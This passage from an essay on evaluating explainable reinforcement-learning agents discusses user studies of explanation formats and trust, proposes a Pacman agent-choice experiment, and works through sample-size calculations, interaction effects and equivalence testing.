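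People with the tree predicted what the car would do significantly better than people with either text. But people with the simplified text rated their explanation more useful than people with the tree rated theirs (p < 0.05). Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the formats. The simplified text did relatively better among people with little experience of computer science, so the higher-rated format may have suited some of them.

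The experiment also suggests that someone who compares two agents by watching one run of each could form a preference even if the agents were identical. Before the predictions, half the participants saw a video in which the car reached a finish line, and half saw one in which it crashed. The same policy produced both videos. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude to the agent afterwards, although they understood its explanation no worse.

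Some researchers treat higher trust as a benefit in itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) lists four hypotheses, one of which is that its explanations would raise trust. The agent in the study makes coffee in a simulated kitchen, and a program generates an image of how the kitchen would have had to look for the agent to act as the user wanted. Seventy people watched the agent fail at four tasks because the researchers had moved, blocked or removed something. Those who saw the images identified the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who did not.

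Trust rose too (p = 0.034), which the researchers count as a success. But they had deliberately trained a brittle agent that couldn't cope with changes to its kitchen, and every participant had just watched it fail four times. By Miller's standard, a good explanation of such an agent should lower trust, as the snow explanations did for the wolf classifier. The rise may still have been justified, because the questionnaire asked about "the tool" and some participants may have been rating the error reports, which they had reason to trust. The study had no choice task, so it doesn't show whether participants would have given the agent more work than it could do.

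### Objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their objective measures with a small game in which a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons.

| Measure | What researchers record | What it leaves open about a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people predict the soldier's next moves | Where hundreds of such moves lead |
| Goal | Whether people pick the soldier's goal from a list | How well the soldier achieves it |
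| Sub-goal | Whether people know what it will do shortly, such as cross a bridge | The same, and researchers have to decide what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Whether people know which change would alter its action | Whether the new action would be any better |
| Task completion | How well a person and an agent do together | Whether the person would have picked this agent |
| Conflict | How often the two get in each other's way | The same |
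| Time taken | How long people need | Whether their answers are right |

Choosing between agents would also fit on this list. Gyevnar and Towers want explanations to be "actionable", meaning that they can change what people do, and picking a different agent is a clear example. An evaluation has to score whether the change is an improvement, because an explanation can also lead people to pick the worse agent.

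Of the existing measures, task completion comes closest to showing whether an explanation helps people choose. Researchers could adapt it by letting each person pick a partner from several agents and then recording how well the team does. A team can also do well without any explanation, which is one reason to include a group that gets none, as the researchers advise.

### An experiment that separates the steps

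An experiment to test how Huber and colleagues explained their choice result could work like this:

1. The researchers train several agents with different reward functions and run each for hundreds of games. They select goals on which the agents rank differently, such as scoring points and surviving, so that no agent is simply the better player.
2. All participants learn the rules and take a quiz. A randomly selected half then get a lesson on what earns points over a whole game, for instance how much Pacman gains by eating four blue ghosts in a row. The others get an equally long lesson on something irrelevant, such as the history of arcade games. Neither lesson mentions the agents.
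3. Within each half, some participants see the agents' behaviour with explanations and some see the same behaviour without them.
4. Participants describe each agent's strategy, estimate its average result on each goal, and choose an agent for each goal from every pair. They earn a bonus for each right answer.
5. A fifth group sees none of the behaviour, only a record of each agent's past results.

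The 2023 study lacked the estimates in step 4. If people name the strategies correctly but expect the cautious agent to score the most points, they have misjudged the results. If their estimates are right and they still pick the wrong agent, more knowledge of Pacman won't help. Cabrera and colleagues suspected this second kind of problem in their test with hotel reviews.

Asking for estimates may itself improve the choices, because it makes people think about results they might otherwise not consider. Some participants should therefore choose before anyone asks them about strategies or scores. Researchers should also report each goal separately, because a false belief about survival might not show up in an average.

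The fifth group's record should come from a different maze, which is closer to what a buyer has in practice. If it came from the same maze and the same goals, people could find the right answer in it, and the results would only measure who was paying attention. Comparing this group with the others would show whether a developer with limited time should write explanations or publish test results.

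If Huber and colleagues are right, the explanation should mainly help people who had the Pacman lesson. The earlier model, ½ + u(d − ½), can give a rough idea of the numbers, where u is the chance of understanding the strategies and d is the chance of then judging the results correctly. In the 2023 study, the control group earned 27% of the points for understanding and the best group earned 55%, so these can serve as values of u. The values of d below are invented.

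| Right choices out of five | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant lesson (d = 0.6) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| Pacman lesson (d = 0.9) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.57 |

These gains are probably generous, because far fewer than 55% of people will have understood both agents in a pair.

### How many people it would take

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the gain, δ, and on how much scores vary between people, measured by the standard deviation σ:

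$$n = \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For a one-tailed test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gain, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842. If people guess at random between two answers on each of five questions, σ is √(5 × ½ × ½), or about 1.12, which can serve as a rough value for everyone.

| What the researchers want to detect | Size, in questions out of five | People per group |
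|---|---|---|
| The effect the 2023 study planned for (0.7σ) | 0.78 | 25 |
| The explanation's gain after the Pacman lesson | 0.57 | 48 |
| Its gain after the irrelevant lesson | 0.14 | 770 |
| The difference between these two gains | 0.43 | 171 |

Huber and colleagues arrived at 28 people per group, close to the 25 here. With groups of 28, a study would detect a gain of 0.14 only about one time in eight. So if d was around 0.6 in 2023, the explanations could have helped exactly as the model predicts, and the study would most likely have missed the gain.

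The last row matters most for testing the researchers' claim that the explanation helps one kind of person more than another. This difference between two gains, called an interaction, is harder to measure than a single gain because it combines the random error of four groups, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. According to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, which here is the explanation's average effect over both lessons. A study therefore needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many if the interaction is half as large.

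According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, adding a second factor that weakens the effect in a two-group experiment by 70% quadruples the number of people needed in each group. With four groups instead of two, an experiment with 100 participants grows to 800. In the Pacman example, the explanation's gain is 75% smaller after the irrelevant lesson than after the Pacman lesson, and the number of people needed per group rises from 48 to 171, or 684 in total. If the Pacman lesson raised d only to 0.75, each group would need about 685 people.

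Asking each person more questions reduces the noise without recruiting more people. Four agents make six pairs, and asking about each pair under three goals gives 18 choices per person instead of five. If the answers were independent, about 215 people per group could then replace the 770. But somebody who believes that survivors score more will repeat the same mistake, so the answers won't be fully independent and the study would need more than 215 people per group.

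All of these numbers depend on d, which nobody has measured. Researchers could measure it before the main experiment by telling people the strategies ("this agent hunts blue ghosts, that one keeps away from all ghosts") and asking which agent will score more. Everyone then knows the strategies, so u is 1 and the share of right answers is d. Asking a hundred people five questions each would measure d to within about five percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if people repeat their mistakes. If the measured d were one half, the researchers could skip the groups without the Pacman lesson, since the model predicts no gain in those groups.

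### Testing for no useful difference

If the experiment finds no significant gain, it could be that the explanation doesn't help or that the study was too small to tell. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a way to distinguish the two. Researchers can show that an effect is too small to matter, although no test can show that it is exactly zero.

To test whether an effect is too small to matter, researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, Δ. They then run two one-tailed tests, one to rule out a true effect of Δ or more and one to rule out a true effect of −Δ or less. If they can reject both, they conclude that the effect lies between −Δ and Δ. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits between those bounds.

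Lakens gives an example from moral psychology. An experiment found that people judged others more harshly after seeing organic food. A replication with 184 people found a difference of only 0.03 points between the two groups on a seven-point scale. The researchers set bounds of 0.384 points in either direction, and the tests against each bound gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. They could therefore reject an effect of 0.384 points or more, which they could not have done from an ordinary non-significant result.

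When theory gives no bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. For a choice between agents, researchers can set a better bound by working out how many points the right choice gains. Picking the blue-ghost agent over the fear-ghosts agent gains about 1,090 points a game. An explanation that raised right choices by five percentage points, or a quarter of a question in five, would gain an average of about 55 points a game on that pair. That is less than the value of six ordinary pills, and many people would not read five counterfactuals to gain it.

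If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with bounds of a quarter of a question needs about 343 people per group for an 80% chance of success. With bounds of half a question, it needs 86. To rule out the gain of 0.14 from the model, researchers would need about 1,070 people per group, which is more than they would need to detect that gain.

The 2023 results pass one half of such a test. A rough 90% interval for the difference between the GANterfactual-RL group and the control group runs from 0.8 fewer right choices to 0.1 more. This rules out a gain of 0.25 right choices but not a substantial loss, so the two groups don't count as equivalent. The bounds were also set after the results were known, when it is easy to pick ones that suit a conclusion. In a new experiment, the researchers would have to set them before collecting data.
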